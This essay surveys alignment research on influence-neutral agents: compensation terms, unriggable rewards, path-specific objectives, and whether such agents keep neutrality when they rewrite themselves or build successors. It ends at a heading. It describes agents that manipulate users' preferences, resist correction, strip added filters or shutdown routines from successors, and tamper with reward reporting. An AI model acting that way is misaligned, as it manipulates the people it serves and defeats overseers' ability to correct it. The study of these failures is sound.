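# Would an agent that is neutral about influencing people stay neutral when it rewrites itself or builds successors?

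## What does it mean for an influence-neutral agent to stay neutral?

An influence-neutral agent is an artificial decision-maker that predicts how its actions will change what people want, but neither seeks nor avoids those changes for the sake of their consequences. Many systems do better when their users change. A news feed, for instance, scores higher with readers whose clicks are easy to predict. Penalising every bad kind of influence would require listing them all, so *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposed removing the agent's incentive to influence people's preferences.

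Software agents can write software, including the programs that replace them, so an influence-neutral agent may be replaced by one that isn't neutral. A *successor* is any agent that carries on the work after the original acts, including a rewritten version of the original. An agent stays neutral only if its successors are neutral too.

### A recommender with a campaign to sell

In an invented example, a news recommender gets a reward of 6 from a reader with varied taste and 10 from a reader whose taste has narrowed to a topic or two. It can run a campaign to narrow a reader's taste, which lowers its reward by 1 and works 90% of the time. It may also write the program that replaces it.

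The standard theory of rational choice says what an ordinary agent does here. The agent gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, multiplies each number by the probability of that outcome given some action, and adds up the results. The total is the action's expected utility:

E[U | a] = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over the outcomes o.

A *maximiser* takes the action with the highest total. For the campaign, that total is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 − 1 = 8.6. Leaving the reader alone brings 6, so the ordinary recommender campaigns. (To say that such an agent "wants" something means only that its objective gives the thing a higher number.)

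The neutral recommender makes the same forecast, that the campaign will probably work. But it values its options as if the reader's taste will follow the *reference course*, the way preferences would have developed had the agent taken some default action. On that course the reader keeps a varied taste and brings in 6, so the campaign is worth 6 − 1 = 5, and the recommender doesn't run it. Several formal constructions produce this way of valuing options, and their differences matter later.

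The ordinary recommender's objective doesn't mention taste, so it narrows the reader's taste purely as a means, one that becomes more attractive the longer the reader stays. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. The first push loses the system 100 by Bob's current preferences, and every later one gains it 100 by his new preferences. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment therefore converts him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. The paper also proves a general version for simple worlds with two possible sets of preferences, where the change cannot be reversed. If the long-run average reward after the change exceeds the best average without it by any fixed margin, influence is optimal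 for a long enough planning horizon. The same reasoning applies to the recommender, because with a reader who returns every day, the gain of 4 recurs and the loss of 1 does not. If the initial loss were larger, the gains would take longer to exceed it, but they eventually would.

### What neutrality is not

Suppose a reader's taste starts to narrow for a reason unrelated to the recommender, perhaps a new job, and the recommender could spend 1 to widen it again. An agent that wants preferences to stay fixed would spend it. A neutral agent would let the taste narrow and then make recommendations that suit it.

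Farquhar and colleagues make this distinction and illustrate it with a small simulated world. An agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into the river. A standard agent does so, while an agent that evaluates its options as if the person will stay put takes the long way. The experimenters then gave the second agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes knocked the person in by accident. When that happened, it deliberately took the short way. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as the right behaviour in many cases, since the agent still responds to the world as it finds it. But a neutral recommender would likewise go on to benefit from a narrowing that it had caused by mistake.

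Neutrality restricts an agent's reasons for acting, but not its effects. Carroll and colleagues define influence by its effects. Under their definition, a policy influences a person if that person's preferences develop differently than they would if the agent did nothing. A neutral agent can therefore influence people a great deal in this sense. Carroll and colleagues also tried an objective that forbids such influence, but in most of their examples its only optimal policy was to do nothing, which is safe but not very useful.

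An agent that cannot predict its influence is harder to tell from a neutral one, because the two may act alike. A recommender that does not know campaigns narrow taste would also expect a campaign to have a cost of 1 and no benefit. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives an example from existing machine learning. A Q-learner, a common kind of learning program, rates each situation by the best next step available from it. Repeated interruptions do not lower those ratings, because the learning rule falsely assumes that the program will always get to take that step. As a result, the program never learns to avoid interruption.

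That is poor protection, for two reasons. First, short-sighted systems can still choose influence that brings an immediate reward. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that looks only one step ahead and so always chooses clickbait, which reduces the reader's later trust. Second, ignorance is a defect that a competent agent would repair in its successor. A neutral agent already has the information that an ignorant one lacks, so better forecasting alone gives it no new motive to influence people.

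Neutrality also differs from wanting people to have the right preferences. A recommender designed to value varied taste might try to make its users' tastes more varied, even if it did worse on its other goals as a result. Someone would first have to decide which tastes are right, and Farquhar and colleagues would rather avoid that decision. Even a well-chosen standard can backfire. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that used this ambition as its standard would push him to become a poet, and he would then reject the standard.

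### Why an ordinary maximiser guards its goals

A maximiser evaluates writing a successor as it does any other action, by how much utility will follow according to its current utility function. A successor with different goals will usually produce less of that utility, so the maximiser will usually avoid building one. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, concluded that almost all systems would protect their utility functions from modification. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on the site Self-Aware Systems, he gives the example of a chess robot that resists having checkers added to its goals because it would then play less chess. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this tendency *goal-content integrity*. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he sets out the wider thesis that agents with very different final goals can be expected to share some intermediate aims, including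 this one. A commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) reports that he ranks the preservation of goals above self-preservation for such agents. Whether an agent needs to survive depends on what its goal is, while its reason to preserve that goal depends much less on what the goal is.

Omohundro's exceptions include a system so poor that it accepts payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system that gives up some of its goals to avoid destruction. In both cases the agent judges the trade by its old goals and expects to lose more of them by refusing.

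Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) raise a more basic challenge in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They grant that keeping a goal helps an agent achieve it, but claim that dropping the goal doesn't violate instrumental rationality, the requirement to take the means to one's ends. They argue that the agent is not failing to pursue the goal before dropping it, and cannot fail at it afterwards because the goal is no longer its own. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one critic responds with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. According to the critic, Marian errs when she decides not to press it, because at that moment she still wants the wall blue and is choosing something that prevents it.

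The disagreement turns on which goals judge the future. Another participant in that discussion puts the choice in symbols. Write V₀ for the agent's values now, Vₜ for its values at a later time t, and sₜ for the state of the world at that time. An agent might maximise either

- E[Σ V₀(sₜ)], which measures every future state by present values, or
- E[Σ Vₜ(sₜ)], which measures each state by whatever values the agent has by then.

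The agent with the upper formula protects its values without being told to, while the agent with the lower one would, if it could, immediately rewrite itself to have goals that are very easy to satisfy. Southan accepts in the same exchange that AI systems may well come to protect their goals, and holds only that instrumental rationality alone does not require it. For the recommender's objective to apply to successors, it therefore has to evaluate them by the values the recommender has when it writes them.

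Even then, goal-content integrity does not clearly support the claim that an agent would stay neutral. A maximiser protects whatever its utility function rewards, but a neutral agent gives certain effects no weight. It is not obvious that such an agent would see any loss if the next agent did give them weight.

### Approving of a copy, and accepting nothing else

An agent is *reflectively consistent* if it would approve of building an agent like itself. It is *reflectively stable* if it would build only agents like itself in the respect at issue. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, explains the difference with a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches some threshold. A satisficer will approve of building another satisficer if that plan reaches the threshold, so it is reflectively consistent. But it may also approve of building a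 maximiser, which reaches the threshold too, so it is not reflectively stable.

In some situations, a satisficer can meet its target only if its successor is a maximiser. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that this is a general danger, and a commenter supplied a worked example. Sally is a satisficer on a game show, with a target of 9 paperclips. A coin toss decides whether she takes home 8 or moves on to a round where the host offers her 9 and then, if she refuses, 10. As a satisficer, she cannot refuse the 9, because it meets her target. Before the toss, she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which falls short. If she first rewrites herself as a maximiser, she will refuse the 9 and take the 10, so she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, which meets the target.

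Other commenters objected to the definition of a satisficer. One proposed putting the ceiling inside the utility function, so that paperclips beyond the ninth add no utility. Sally would then expect 8.5 whether or not she rewrote herself, so she would have no reason to do it or to refuse, but stability requires that she refuse. Armstrong replied that such an agent was already a maximiser with a bounded utility function.

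A safeguard can also fail the weaker test. For example, an ordinary click-maximising recommender with an added filter that blocks campaigns would leave the filter out of its successor, because a successor scores 8.6 on the recommender's objective without the filter and 6 with it. Arbital makes the same point about a shutdown routine that programmers add to an agent whose goals do not call for one. The agent removes the routine once it can edit its own code.

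By contrast, nothing in the neutral recommender's objective favours the campaign, so it has no reason to reject a neutral successor. But to be stable, it must reject a successor that campaigns, and whether it does depends on how its objective treats influence by another agent.

Stability does not guarantee good behaviour. Yudkowsky's standard example of a stable goal is filling the world with paperclips. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* adds that errors in such goals do not go away as an agent improves, whereas an agent that is bad at physics can be expected to fix that as it becomes more capable. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill because he judges the change by his current values, and a paperclip maximiser would refuse a cure for the same reason. A campaigning recommender that considered returning to neutrality would compare 8.6 for campaigning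 with 6 for neutrality and keep campaigning, so a single lapse could be permanent.

There is little evidence from real systems. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) found that preferences became less stable as language models grew larger and more capable. It did not cover influence on people, and the models it tested are now old.

### The button as a stand-in for changed preferences

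Most of the relevant theory is about agents whose goals can be switched. In Arbital's version of the problem, an agent pursues one utility function until somebody presses a button, and another one afterwards. The agent should keep the button working even if it can modify itself, and it should not try to prevent or cause a press. This is difficult because one function usually offers more utility than the other, which gives the agent a reason to do one or the other.

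The recommender case has the same structure. Let "the button is pressed" stand for "people's preferences have changed". The unpressed state is worth 6, the pressed state is worth 10, and the campaign is a way of pressing the button. The three requirements are then that the recommender must keep serving whatever taste readers actually have, must not try to stop that taste from changing, and must not try to change it. Arbital treats the switch as a very simple case of the larger problem of letting an agent's goals depend on facts about people without giving it a reason to manipulate those facts.

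This is a large simplification, though, because a press happens at a moment and everyone can see it, while preferences shift by degrees. Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* describes preferences as layered and partly constructed through interaction with the technology itself. Farquhar and colleagues list the difficulty of observing beliefs and other psychological states as one obstacle to their own method. An agent may not know whether the "press" has happened, or how far it has gone.

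Avoiding influence is also harder for a recommender than for an agent that can leave a button alone, because almost anything it recommends will affect users' tastes. In a simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, users grew more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations made their preferences drift. The reference course is harder to define as well. It is easy to picture the button unpressed, but the reference course for a recommender depends on what a reader would have wanted without it, and *Optimisation in manipulating humans* concedes that it is not clear how to define such hypothetical preferences.

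Because of these differences, failures in the button case are more informative about the general problem than successes. A general method for keeping agents neutral about preferences ought to handle the easy case of a single, visible, all-or-nothing change, so a method that fails there for reasons not specific to buttons is not a general method. A fix that works for the button may not work more generally, because it may rely on the agent knowing exactly when the press occurs or being able to act without causing one.

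## How is neutrality written into an agent's objective?

The methods below make an agent neutral by changing the values it puts on outcomes, and they leave its forecasts unchanged. A designer can compensate the agent for the difference that a change in people's preferences would make, tie its reward to an event it cannot influence, or have its objective ignore every effect that passes through those preferences. Another way would be to give the agent a false belief, such as making a recommender believe that people's tastes never change. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gives two reasons against this approach even in the case of an agent made to believe that nobody will ever press its shutdown button. That belief is hard to define in basic terms, and nobody can predict what a very capable agent will do with a false belief.

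### Compensating the agent

The earliest of these methods is a rescaling of utilities that Armstrong (2010) described in a technical report, *Utility indifference*. He imagines a person ready to blow up an AI at the first sign that it has turned against people. The AI then has a reason to seize the explosives or stop the person. It would lose that reason if it valued being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully. To set those two utilities equal by hand, a designer would have to know how much the AI values defection, and a designer who knew that would make defection worthless to it instead. Armstrong's method requires only that the designer can edit the utility function and define one event.

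Call the event X, with outcomes X = 1 and X = 0. Sort all possible worlds into groups that share the same history up to the moment when X happens. Within a group E, let E₁ be the worlds where X = 1 and E₀ the worlds where X = 0. U(E₁) and U(E₀) are their average utilities, weighted by probability. The new utility function v is

- v = u, in worlds where X = 0;
- v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀), in worlds where X = 1.

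The added amount, −U(E₁) + U(E₀), is a *compensation term*, which makes the agent expect the same utility whether or not X happens. The term is constant within a group, so the average of v over E₁ is U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀) = U(E₀), which is also its average over E₀. If X = 1 has probability p, the agent expects p × U(E₀) + (1 − p) × U(E₀) = U(E₀), which does not depend on p.

For the recommender, let X = 1 mean that the reader's taste narrows. After a campaign, a reader with narrow taste is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and a reader with varied taste is worth 6 − 1 = 5, so the compensation term is −9 + 5 = −4. The campaign's value falls from 8.6 to 0.9 × (9 − 4) + 0.1 × 5 = 5, while leaving the reader alone is still worth 6. If taste narrows for some other reason, the recommender gets 10 − 10 + 6 = 6, so it has no reason to prevent that either.

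Armstrong wanted X to be something like a quantum measurement, partly because its probability stays constant and partly because both outcomes stay possible. If the agent learns that X = 0 cannot happen, U(E₀) becomes zero divided by zero. A campaign that was certain to work would cause this problem, because there would be no world in which the campaign ran and taste stayed varied. With a button, the designer can prevent this by putting a chance device on the wire, so that the signal always has a tiny probability of failing. The designer can't do the same for an article's effect on a reader's taste, because there is no wire between them.

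Grouping the worlds is also difficult. People probably cannot sort all possible worlds by history, and Armstrong considers it potentially dangerous to let the AI do it. He shows that the agent can start with coarse groups and refine them later, but his proof assumes that X is independent of everything before it. Narrowing is much more likely after a campaign, so the proof does not cover the recommender. The recommender would have to start with groups that separate histories with a campaign from those without one.

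### When people are still choosing the agent's values

Armstrong's 2015 paper applies compensation to agents that learn their values from people. The problem is that these agents' existing values give them a reason to influence what they learn. In his "Cake or Death" example, an agent thinks it equally likely that baking cakes is right and that killing people is right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask a person first. Suppose it knows that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, for a utility of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay undecided and cause three deaths, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. So it doesn't ask. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have wanted to ask, and would even have given up some utility to get the answer.

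Armstrong proposes a rule to exclude this, which he calls "conservation of expected ethics". For every candidate utility function u, statement h and action a,

E[P(u is correct | h, a)] = P(u is correct | h).

The agent can still learn, but no action can shift what it expects to conclude. The rule has to hold for every statement h, because some statements combine values with facts about what the agent can do. Suppose the agent can make three of one option or one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is easier to make. If it is going to be told that the right option is the harder one, its probabilities that cake is right and that death is right both stay at one half. But its expected utility drops from 1.5 to 1, so it would prefer not to be told.

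Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that satisfies this rule, so he returned to compensation. An agent with utility function u receives a signal to adopt v. The signal passes through a chance device that almost always lets it through. When it gets through, the agent's utility becomes

v − E[v | u→v] + E[u | u→u],

plus constants left over from earlier changes. Here u→v means that the signal arrived and u→u that the device blocked it for good. In expectation the two v terms cancel, leaving E[u | u→u]. Before the change, the agent therefore acts as if it will pursue u forever, and afterwards it pursues v wholeheartedly. The formula requires that utilities be bounded, or at least that the agent can produce only a bounded amount.

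For the recommender, suppose u scores articles against a record of the reader's varied taste, for a total of 6, and v scores them against an updated record, for a total of 10. The campaign lowers either total by 1. The recommender's expected score is 9 − 9 + 5 = 5 after a successful campaign and 6 if it leaves the reader alone.

This result depends on using a stored record. Armstrong's proof of indifference assumes that steering the change neither lowers nor raises u. Suppose instead that u counts actual clicks on a varied selection of articles, and that a reader whose taste has narrowed clicks on only 3 of them. Blocking the signal does not restore the reader's taste, so narrowing lowers E[u | u→u] from 6 to 3. The recommender would give up 1 unit of u to prevent the narrowing, so it is protecting a taste and isn't neutral. A button need not cause this problem, because pressing it can change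 the agent's goal without changing how achievable the old goal is. A change in the reader's preferences changes the agent's goal and can also change how achievable the old goal is.

The formula also counts only u before the change, so the agent will sacrifice any amount of what it will value later for a tiny gain now. A recommender that expected taste to narrow next month would give up all 10 points of later reward for an extra 0.01 today. Armstrong accepts this effect to get indifference.

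Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, recast compensation as a single payment. An agent has reward function R until time t and R′ afterwards. Just after the switch it receives a *corrective reward*:

C = V*(R) − V(R′).

V*(R) is the most the agent could have expected under the old reward from its present position, and V(R′) is what it expects under the new one. When the agent plans before the switch, the expected value of R′ cancels and only V*(R) remains. Such an agent provably acts optimally for R up to the switch and for R′ after it. For the recommender, the comparison is the same as before, 5 against 6, again provided that the old reward does not depend on the reader's new taste. The method also requires a definite time for the switch, which the narrowing of the reader's taste does not have.

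The same idea applies when the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, changes but the reward stays the same. The correction is then the difference between the reward the agent expects under the old policy and under the new one. This difference is zero for the Q-learner described earlier, because its estimates don't depend on the policy it will actually follow. Sarsa, a related learning program, needs the correction because it updates its estimates using the next action it actually takes.

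### Rewards the agent cannot rig

Compensation cancels the benefit of influencing an event. Another approach makes the reward depend on a different event that the agent cannot influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this approach with a robot that works at the door of a concert venue and later at the bar.

Half of the people who arrive are old enough to drink, and each person looks the right age with probability 2/3. The robot can give out a wristband that says "18 and over", refuse one, or check the person's ID, which lowers its reward by 1. Afterwards a human checks one attendee in a hundred, corrects any mistaken decision and takes 1 from the robot's reward for it. At the bar, the robot earns 1 for each drink it serves to somebody with a wristband and loses 1 for each it serves to somebody without one.

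If the robot assesses people honestly, it gives wristbands to those who look old enough. It makes a mistake one time in three, and the human catches one mistake in a hundred, so the expected penalty is 1/300. Half of the attendees end up with wristbands and get a drink. The total is

−1/300 + 1/2 = 149/300, or about 0.50 per person.

If the robot gives everyone a wristband, 1 person in 200 is under age and gets caught. The robot then loses 1 and sells no drink. Everybody else brings in 1:

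(1/200) × (−1) + (199/200) × 1 = 99/100.

So the robot gives everyone a wristband. Each of its jobs is specified well enough on its own. With the door reward alone, it would assess people honestly, and with the bar reward alone, it would serve only people with wristbands. Combining the two causes the problem, because the robot's decisions at the door can then increase its reward at the bar. A recommender is in the same position when it shapes the tastes it is rewarded for satisfying.

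An event is *unriggable* if its expected probability, given any history so far, is the same under every policy the agent could follow. For example, "is over 18" is unriggable, unlike "has a wristband". Armstrong and O'Rourke give two ways to build unriggable events from riggable ones.

The *policy counterfactual* replaces the event X with Y, "X would have happened if the agent had followed a default policy". The agent works out from its observations how the world probably started, and then calculates how likely X would have been from there:

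P(Y | history) = Σ P(start s | history) × P(X | start s, default policy), summed over the possible starts s.

The agent's actions may help it learn how the world started, but they can't change the start, so Y is unriggable. In the robot example, the default policy could be to check everybody's ID. Under that policy people get a wristband exactly when they are old enough, so the bar reward now depends on age. The same kind of arithmetic then gives 50/300 for honest assessment and 49/300 for giving everyone a wristband. The large gain from rigging has disappeared, and the door penalty is enough to make honest assessment score higher. The default policy doesn't have to be a good one. Under the original rewards, always checking ID would score −1 per person.

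For the recommender, let Y be "the reader's taste would have narrowed if the recommender had shown random articles", and suppose Y has a 20% probability. Leaving the reader alone is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8. The campaign doesn't change the 20%, so it is worth 5.8.

But the reward now depends on Y instead of X. If a reader's taste has narrowed but would have stayed varied under the default policy, the recommender keeps serving the varied taste that the reader no longer has. Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise this problem in their own setting, where people may want to use X to control the agent in the real world.

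They designed the *causal counterfactual* for that purpose. It uses a pair of unriggable events. Y₁ is a part of X that the agent can neither cause nor prevent, and Y₀ is such a part of "not X". Formally, the probability of Y₁ after any history must not exceed the lowest probability of X that any policy could produce, and the same goes for Y₀ and "not X". Each event must also be independent of the reward that goes with it, and at least one of them must always remain possible. If R₁ is the reward meant for X and R₀ the reward meant for "not X", the agent's reward is

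R₀ if Y₀ happens, R₁ if Y₁ happens, and nothing otherwise.

Once X is certain whatever the agent does, Y₀ is impossible, so the agent maximises R₁. Its behaviour therefore depends on the real event. At the venue, the two events come from the human's random checks and are "a human checked this person, who was of age" and "a human checked this person, who was not". The robot's bar reward counts only when one of them occurs. The robot cannot predict the checks or change anybody's age, so it gives out wristbands honestly and later serves whoever is wearing one.

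Applying this to taste takes an extra step, because a campaign changes the taste that a human will find when interviewing the reader afterward, whereas a robot's decision at the door doesn't affect anyone's age. The designer would have to shield some readers from the recommender, for example by secretly replacing one feed in a hundred with an editor's selection, and count only the rewards from those readers. A campaign then has no effect on any taste that counts. Its value is 0.05, against 0.06 for leaving the reader alone, which are the earlier values of 5 and 6 divided by a hundred. If a reader's taste did narrow, the recommender would serve the new taste, as a neutral agent should. This works only if the recommender can never tell which readers are shielded, because no action would bring any reward for a reader it knew to be unshielded.

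### Ignoring effects that pass through preferences

Farquhar and colleagues start from *delicate state*, their term for any part of the world for which it is hard to specify a reward and which deliberate action can easily harm. People's preferences are their main example. The price of an asset is another, since a trading system that deliberately moved it might be breaking the law.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides a tool for finding out whether an agent has a reason to influence something like a reader's taste. The tool, a *causal influence diagram*, uses boxes and arrows to show which variables affect which, with special boxes for the agent's decision and its utility. For a recommender, one arrow runs directly from the choice of articles to clicks, and another route runs from the articles to the reader's taste and then to clicks.

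An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if changing only that variable, to the value another action would have given it, would change the agent's expected utility. The ordinary recommender's best action is the campaign, worth 8.6. If the campaign and its cost stayed the same but the reader had the taste that would have developed without the campaign, the total would fall to 6 − 1 = 5, so the recommender has a control incentive over taste. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when its arrows lead from the decision to the variable and on to the utility. When such a path exists, whether there is an incentive depends on the numbers.

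*MONA* (2025) applies this test to a training method in which the agent optimises only one step ahead. When such an agent acts, it has a control incentive over the immediate state and reward but not over later ones, whereas an ordinary learning agent has one over all of them.

To remove the incentive, a designer has to break the path. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) observes that a designer can't do much about articles influencing opinions, but can change how opinions enter the objective. Farquhar and colleagues do this by changing the diagram that the agent uses to evaluate its actions. They delete every arrow from the agent's actions to the delicate state, which here is the reader's taste. They also delete the arrows to it from the rest of the world, because an action could otherwise affect taste indirectly, for instance by getting the reader to visit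 more often. Articles still influence taste in reality, but the agent leaves that influence out of its calculation.

The result is a *path-specific objective*. Write a for the action under consideration, ā for a default action and Z for the delicate state. The value of a is then

E[U(a, Z as it would be under ā)].

In this calculation, preferences follow the reference course, while everything else responds to the agent's real action. The agent also assumes that it will later act as it currently expects to. The neutral recommender in the earlier example used this calculation. A simpler version, which Farquhar and colleagues trace to Everitt and colleagues, is to learn a model of the user's preferences, freeze it and reward the agent according to it.

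Removing the incentive to control readers' taste achieves little if the agent still has an incentive to control a proxy for it. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* notes that an incentive to control one variable can lead to the same decisions as an incentive to control another. If readers with narrow taste also stay longer on the site, a recommender whose objective counts time on site may narrow readers' taste just as effectively. The designer has to find such proxies and account for them in the diagram.

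*Discovering Agents* (2022) concludes more generally that incentive analysis based on diagrams may be unreliable, and it lists the work of Farquhar and colleagues among the affected applications. It tests for goals by checking whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. On one plausible reading of a recommender example, the system does adapt to changes in how its recommendations influence people, which suggests that it influences them in a goal-directed way. If that conclusion is right, a designer can remove the correct arrow from the diagram and still have a recommender that aims to influence people's opinions.

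### Why experiments cannot measure the effect

The path-specific objective depends on what would happen if the recommender ran a campaign but the reader's taste developed as if it hadn't. No reader is ever in that situation. A randomised trial can show what happens to readers who see the campaign and to readers who don't, but in general those results are not enough to determine what would happen in that situation.

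Take an invented case. Readers visit the site either daily or occasionally. Daily visitors develop narrow taste, and occasional visitors don't. A reader is worth 10 if they visit daily and have narrow taste, and nothing otherwise. In a trial, half the readers visit daily with the campaign and half visit daily without it. There are at least two kinds of population that would produce this result:

- The campaign has no effect on anybody's visits. The half who visit daily with it would also have visited daily without it, so they would have had narrow taste anyway. The path-specific value, before the campaign's cost, is 5.
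- The campaign turns every daily visitor into an occasional one and every occasional visitor into a daily one. Those who visit daily with it would have visited occasionally without it, so on the reference course their taste stays varied. The path-specific value is 0.

A trial of any size would give the same results for both populations. The difficulty is that the frequency of visits affects the reward along a path that the objective keeps and also along a path through taste that it cuts. To calculate the value, the agent needs to know how often the same reader would visit both with and without the campaign. Farquhar and colleagues rely on a theorem of Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, which shows that experiments cannot identify a path-specific effect when a variable affects the outcome along both a kept path and a cut one. The general model used by Farquhar and colleagues contains such a variable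 whenever effects last more than one time step.

A simulation avoids the problem because its programmer can run the same simulated reader twice with the same random numbers. Outside a simulation, somebody has to assume how a person's responses to different actions are related, and data cannot fully test those assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a poor estimate of the reference course still removes the control incentive, as long as the estimate does not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. The agent would then be neutral but might choose badly.

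### Choosing the reference course

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate how preferences would have developed. The designer can simulate a trusted default policy, write down a rule for how preferences usually change, or assume that current preferences stay fixed. They consider the simulated policy the most principled. None of the three gives the recommender a reason to run its campaign, since the campaign lowers its payoff by 1 and changes nothing under any of these estimates. But the three estimates can lead to different recommendations.

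Suppose that a varied selection of articles earns 6 from a reader with varied taste and 2 from a reader with narrow taste, while a narrow selection earns 3 and 10. If the reference course gives a 20% chance that the reader's taste will narrow, the varied selection is worth 5.2 and the narrow one 4.4. If it gives a 50% chance, they are worth 4 and 6.5. The choice of reference course therefore determines whether the recommender shows the varied selection or the narrow one. If people come to like what they see, showing the narrow selection will itself narrow the reader's taste, a side effect that the objective ignores.

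One approach is to compare an agent's influence with how people's preferences would develop naturally. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes the ideal baseline as the preferences users would develop if they knew about all the available content and could choose freely. Nobody can observe such users, so the paper substitutes users who see random recommendations. It treats staying close to the preferences that develop under random recommendations, or to the user's initial preferences, as a sign of safety. Its training objective adds up how well the recommendations suit the user's current preferences, initial preferences and preferences under random recommendations.

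In a simulation that gave the three scores equal weight, a system trained for long-term reward scored lower by users' current preferences (5.28 instead of 7.49), but higher by their initial preferences (6.21 instead of −0.08) and by the random-feed preferences (4.57 instead of −1.09). This objective spreads the risk of choosing the wrong reference, but it isn't neutral, because it still includes current preferences. The system can still gain by changing them, though less than before.

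In their 2024 comparison of objectives, Carroll and colleagues examine what each reference commits a designer to. If the agent judges everything by a person's initial preferences, it can lock them in. Suppose that Bob, from the earlier example, already believes in conspiracy theories when he starts using the system. An agent with this objective keeps showing them to him, and if he happens to lose interest, it draws him back in. Using the course that preferences would take without the agent avoids this, because Bob would drift away from conspiracy theories if left alone. The corresponding objective weights each possible set of preferences θ by its probability at time t under a policy of doing nothing:

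E[Σₜ Σ_θ P(θ at time t | do nothing) × R_θ(t)].

Here R_θ(t) is the reward at time t as judged by preferences θ. An agent with this objective won't try to help people improve beyond what they would have become anyway, which would be a serious defect in a tutor or a therapy chatbot. The objective also doesn't prevent all influence. The would-be poet keeps his ambition if nobody intervenes, so the agent still pushes him into a life he will hate.

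Carroll and colleagues assume that a policy of doing nothing exists, and acknowledge that it is hard to specify in practice. They also show that the mathematics alone doesn't determine the reference course. A different story with the same probabilities and rewards as Bob's can make the influence look desirable. Whoever picks the reference course therefore has to decide which changes in people are acceptable, a decision that neutrality had seemed to avoid.

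The designer must also decide when the reference course begins. Carroll and colleagues start it when the agent first meets the person, and the policy counterfactual starts it at the beginning of the world. Farquhar and colleagues restart it from the present at each decision. The difference matters once the agent has changed somebody by accident. A recommender that goes back to the first meeting keeps serving the taste the reader would have had on that course. One that restarts from the present takes the new taste as its starting point, so every accidental change becomes part of the next reference course.

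## Would the agent approve of its own objective if it could rewrite itself?

An agent approves of its own objective if it expects that replacing the objective would not lead to better results, as judged by that same objective. Ordinary maximisers usually do approve of theirs, but a neutral agent may not, because its objective can contain a compensation term or a reference course that the agent will later calculate differently.

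### Which agents keep their utility functions?

The argument that an ordinary maximiser protects its goals holds only under certain conditions. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* limits it to agents that understand how their code affects the world. *Closest stable alternative preferences*, a forum post, calls the general result almost a theorem, with exceptions that include cases where other agents care about the maximiser's internal structure and not just its decisions.

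Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved a precise version. At every time step, the agent in their model chooses both an action in the world and the policy it will follow at the next step. (In a variant it chooses its next utility function, and the policy follows from that.) It can make any change at any time. The agent values the future from time t as

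E[Σ γ^(k−t) × u(hₖ)], summed over all steps k from t onwards.

Here hₖ is everything that has happened up to step k, u scores each step between 0 and 1, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The formula leaves two things open, namely whose utility function u is and whose policy produces the later actions. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Judges later steps by | Expects later actions from | Effect |
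|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | either policy | seeks to rewrite itself |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | has no preference about rewriting |
| Realistic | its present utility function | the policy it will actually have | avoids rewrites that lower its present utility |

The hedonistic agent does best by adopting a utility function that always returns 1. With γ = 0.9, it then expects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the highest total possible. In the paper's example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it submit a command in place of a move. It uses the bug to replace its utility function in this way, and then has no reason to play well.

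The ignorant agent assigns the same value to every rewrite because it assumes its current policy will keep choosing its actions. It might therefore install a good policy or one that wrecks the agent's hardware.

Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy the realistic agent adopts will choose actions that are optimal by the agent's original utility function. Suppose the agent considers a new policy that would act worse after some possible observation. The model gives every observation a probability above zero, so installing that policy would lower the agent's expected utility, and an optimal agent won't install it. The next policy is therefore optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to the one after that. The guarantee covers only situations the agent can reach. Hibbard had already shown that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, but this theorem covers all optimal policies,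 including those that break ties at random.

The theorem implies that a realistic agent will keep its original objective, whether or not that objective is good. The agent will resist designers who try to correct it, and if its utility function is supposed to change as it learns, it will turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and also note that the chess program might still tamper with the board software so that it reports wins. A click-maximising recommender that runs a campaign does something similar, because it keeps its objective and changes the reader whose clicks are counted. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes from this line of research that an agent will treat the people who set and enforce its goals as part of an environment to be shaped.

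### What the theorem assumes

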